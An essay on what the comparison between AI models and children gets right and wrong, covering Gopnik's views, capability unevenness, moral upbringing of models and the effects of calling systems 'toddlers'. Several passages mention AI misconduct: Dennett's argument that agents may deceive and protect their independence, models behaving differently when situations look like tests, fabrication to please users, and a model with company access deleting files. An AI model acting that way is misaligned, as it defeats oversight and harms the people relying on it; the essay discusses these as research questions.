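In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) tells stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. A golem is a clay figure that someone brings to life, and it often gets out of control. In the stone soup story, travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and villagers add carrots, onions and chicken until it tastes good. According to a John Templeton Foundation report on one of her talks, Gopnik considers the soup the better description of present AI, because AI's richness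 comes from what millions of people have contributed.

On this view, asking whether a model is cleverer than a six-year-old is like asking whether a library is. Gopnik made this point in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025, when she asked the economist Tyler Cowen whether he or the library at Berkeley knows more. Her own group has tested models on children's problems, but partly to find out what anyone could learn from other people's text.

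The library comparison leaves out Claude's ability to combine facts, though. A library may hold one book that places Dallas in Texas and another that gives Austin as the capital of Texas, but a reader has to put the two together, whereas Claude did so itself. The knowledge came from people's writing in both cases, and we can't judge from that how much a system can do with it.

Cowen objected that the *Science* article leaves out reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and can solve economics problems he has just made up. Gopnik replied that these models pick up patterns in the steps people took to solve problems and reproduce them in a new setting. She compared this to a child who has learned the formula for multiplication. But a child who can apply the formula to new numbers can multiply, even though Gopnik's description of the models may be fair.

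Gopnik also said she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and discovered something new about the world. Cowen thought systems were already doing this in biology, and the two didn't agree.

Cowen's objection is stronger when a system acts as well as reasons. Developers now reward models for completing tasks and connect them to tools such as a web browser. In May 2025, two months after the *Science* article, Anthropic said its model Claude Opus 4 had worked independently for seven hours on a programming job at the Japanese company Rakuten. This was the company's account of its own product, but the general method is well known. The system runs a program, reads the error message and changes its next attempt, whereas a library doesn't look in another book when the first one fails to answer your question.

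Gopnik's reply to Cowen was about reasoning and didn't deal with systems like this. But when someone at the talk asked what would change her mind, she described a system that could explore the external world by itself and change "what it thought based on its exploration". A programming agent does a little of this when it tries things and uses the results, but it works only inside a computer, and its network usually doesn't change as a result of the job. Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents are possible in principle, but they think systems that try to find things out for themselves, as some robots do, are still very far from human abilities.

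Comparing a model to a library suits one fresh from pretraining better than one that works towards a goal for hours. Before giving the second kind a job, people need to know what it will try to achieve and what it has access to, questions that don't arise with a library.

### Will a model outgrow its mistakes?

A three-year-old who says "goed" will say "went" within a few years. People who call a model's mistakes childish often expect the model to outgrow them too. Children and models do both learn from examples, and newer models, like older children, usually make fewer mistakes.

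A child stops saying "goed" because she keeps hearing "went", and the same brain that made the mistake learns from what she hears. A released model doesn't learn from its conversations in this way. Without new training, or notes that its software supplies each time, it will still make the same mistake next year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 as a separate model from davinci-003, so GPT-4's improvements over davinci-003 are not a case of one model developing as a child does.

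The prediction is often right if we apply it to the next model instead. But the evidence for it comes from earlier models, not from children, and some errors have lasted much longer than others. GPT-4o solved tool problems that GPT-3.5 had failed to solve, but o1, like GPT-4, still did worse on ciphers when the answer was improbable. That weakness probably comes from learning to predict text, which is still part of how developers train models. To forecast whether an error will go away, we need to know what causes it and whether developers are changing that.

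The idea of growing up also suggests a timetable and an end point. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's analogy, OpenAI's models went from preschool to high school in four years, which takes a child more than ten. Children's abilities then improve more slowly once they become adults. But children's development is no guide to how soon models will next improve, or to whether their progress will level off when they are about as capable as adults.

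### Is a model that fails a toddler's task harmless?

If a child can't yet count to four, we can safely assume she can't do algebra, because children's abilities mostly develop together. Like Franklin's prediction about lightning, this inference relies on things that regularly occur together, and we don't need to know exactly why they do.

In models, these abilities don't go together closely enough, as GPT-5.4's very different scores for memory and visual reasoning showed. Computer scientists noticed such contrasts long before language models existed. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, quote Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. So a machine could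 already beat most adults at one task and fail at another that a toddler can do. Melanie Mitchell thinks people keep being surprised by this because they assume that whatever feels easy to them must be easy for a machine.

Toddlers are mostly harmless because they are small, adults watch them, and they can't write programs or talk a stranger into transferring money. These reasons don't apply to a model that writes good code and has access to a company's computers. It could delete the company's files even if it can't count stacked blocks.

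Gopnik doesn't think a system has to be clever in the way a child is to have large effects. She told Cowen that print changed the world radically, while a kitten, which is an intelligent agent, probably won't change it much. Accepting her view of models therefore gives no reason to treat them as harmless.

We can still infer that a model that loses track of a line among several others in a *BabyVision* puzzle shouldn't read wiring diagrams without supervision, because both tasks need the same ability. The weakness could even make the model more dangerous if people trust it with the diagrams because it writes well.

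### Can a model be brought up to be good?

Children learn how to behave partly from stories, other people's example and adults' approval. Developers train language models with all three in some form. Pretraining text contains many stories about good and bad conduct, and post-training supplies examples and rewards. Anthropic also trains Claude with written principles that it calls a constitution. These similarities make it natural to hope that training will teach a model to behave well, as a good upbringing teaches a child.

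Comparing a model with a child is difficult partly because psychologists don't fully understand why upbringing works when it does. Children may be born with some concern for others, but the best-known evidence that babies prefer helpers now looks doubtful. It probably also matters that children depend on the people who bring them up, want to be liked by them, and have to go on living with anyone they hurt. Nobody has shown that anything in a model's training has the same effect.

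Parents and developers also want different things. Gopnik describes caregiving as giving someone the resources to achieve their own goals. She also argues that a protective family lets children turn out differently from one another, and mentions that she and her five siblings did. A company that sells a model wants it to pursue its users' goals, within limits, and to behave predictably. If good care does what Gopnik describes, raising a child is an odd analogy for making a reliable product.

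Gopnik told Cowen that models still make things up because their training rewards what people will like rather than what is true. Some children also learn to please adults instead of being honest, but their parents see them in many situations over many years. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about AI systems that are agents. According to Millhouse and colleagues' summary of his talk, he argued that agents have reasons to deceive others and protect their independence, whatever their goals. He therefore wanted AI systems to suggest solutions and people to choose among them. If a system did have such reasons, we could learn little from its good behaviour in front of its developers about how it would behave elsewhere.

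So the analogy makes it worth investigating whether a model will turn out good, but doesn't make it probable that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for analogies in general. Researchers can investigate this question in ways that parents can't. They can put copies of one model through thousands of invented temptations and compare what it does when the situation looks like a test with what it does when it doesn't. They can also change the activity inside the network to find out what its decisions depend on.

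### What the comparison is good for

Analogies can suggest experiments even when they are too weak to support a conclusion. Researchers who test models have borrowed control questions, unfamiliar machines and the naughty teddy from child psychologists. Borrowing these methods doesn't require a model to be like a child in any other way.

Models can also show what children could learn from their experience, as the models trained on babies' recordings did with the sounds of English. Those results don't show whether the babies learned in the same way, so that question is still part of what Hesse calls the neutral analogy.

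The comparison also helps expose double standards. Models' failures on altered false-belief stories looked like a serious defect until researchers found that adults had trouble with the stories too. Other double standards favour models. A school would cancel the result of a pupil who had seen the exam paper beforehand, but companies have often published scores on tests that may have been in their models' training text.

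Even an analogy that guides research for a long time can mislead researchers. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched for the same regular patterns in the light. Quantum theory later provided the real explanation. The historian Nancy Stepan warned that a misleading analogy can become so entrenched that researchers "construct… data that conform to it". The formula in *CogLM* shows how this could happen with children and models, because it would assign ages to models even if their development were nothing like children's.

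### Sympathy and condescension

Calling a system a "child" also affects how people feel about it. *Against AI*, in the New York Review of Books, describes women in the field who spoke of their machines as children they were raising, and some who admitted feeling maternal towards them. It also describes a 2015 talk in which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, with a large photograph of her son behind her, explained that children learn to see from real-world experiences and examples. Li credited this insight with her breakthrough in machine vision, so she found the comparison useful as well as affectionate.

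We forgive children's mistakes because they are still learning, and we expect their parents to take responsibility. Users who think of a chatbot as a child may be just as patient when it gives them bad medical advice, even though it is a product that a company sold them. Mitchell warns about a related effect of words such as "reading". When a program extracts information from a text, people say that it reads, and then assume that it does the other things readers do. Describing a model as "growing up" or being "raised" can mislead people in the same way.

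Other people hear "toddler" and stop paying attention. They may dismiss a model's good results as imitation, or be careless about what they let it do. A company that would never give a new contractor all its passwords might give them to a system its staff think of as a clever three-year-old.
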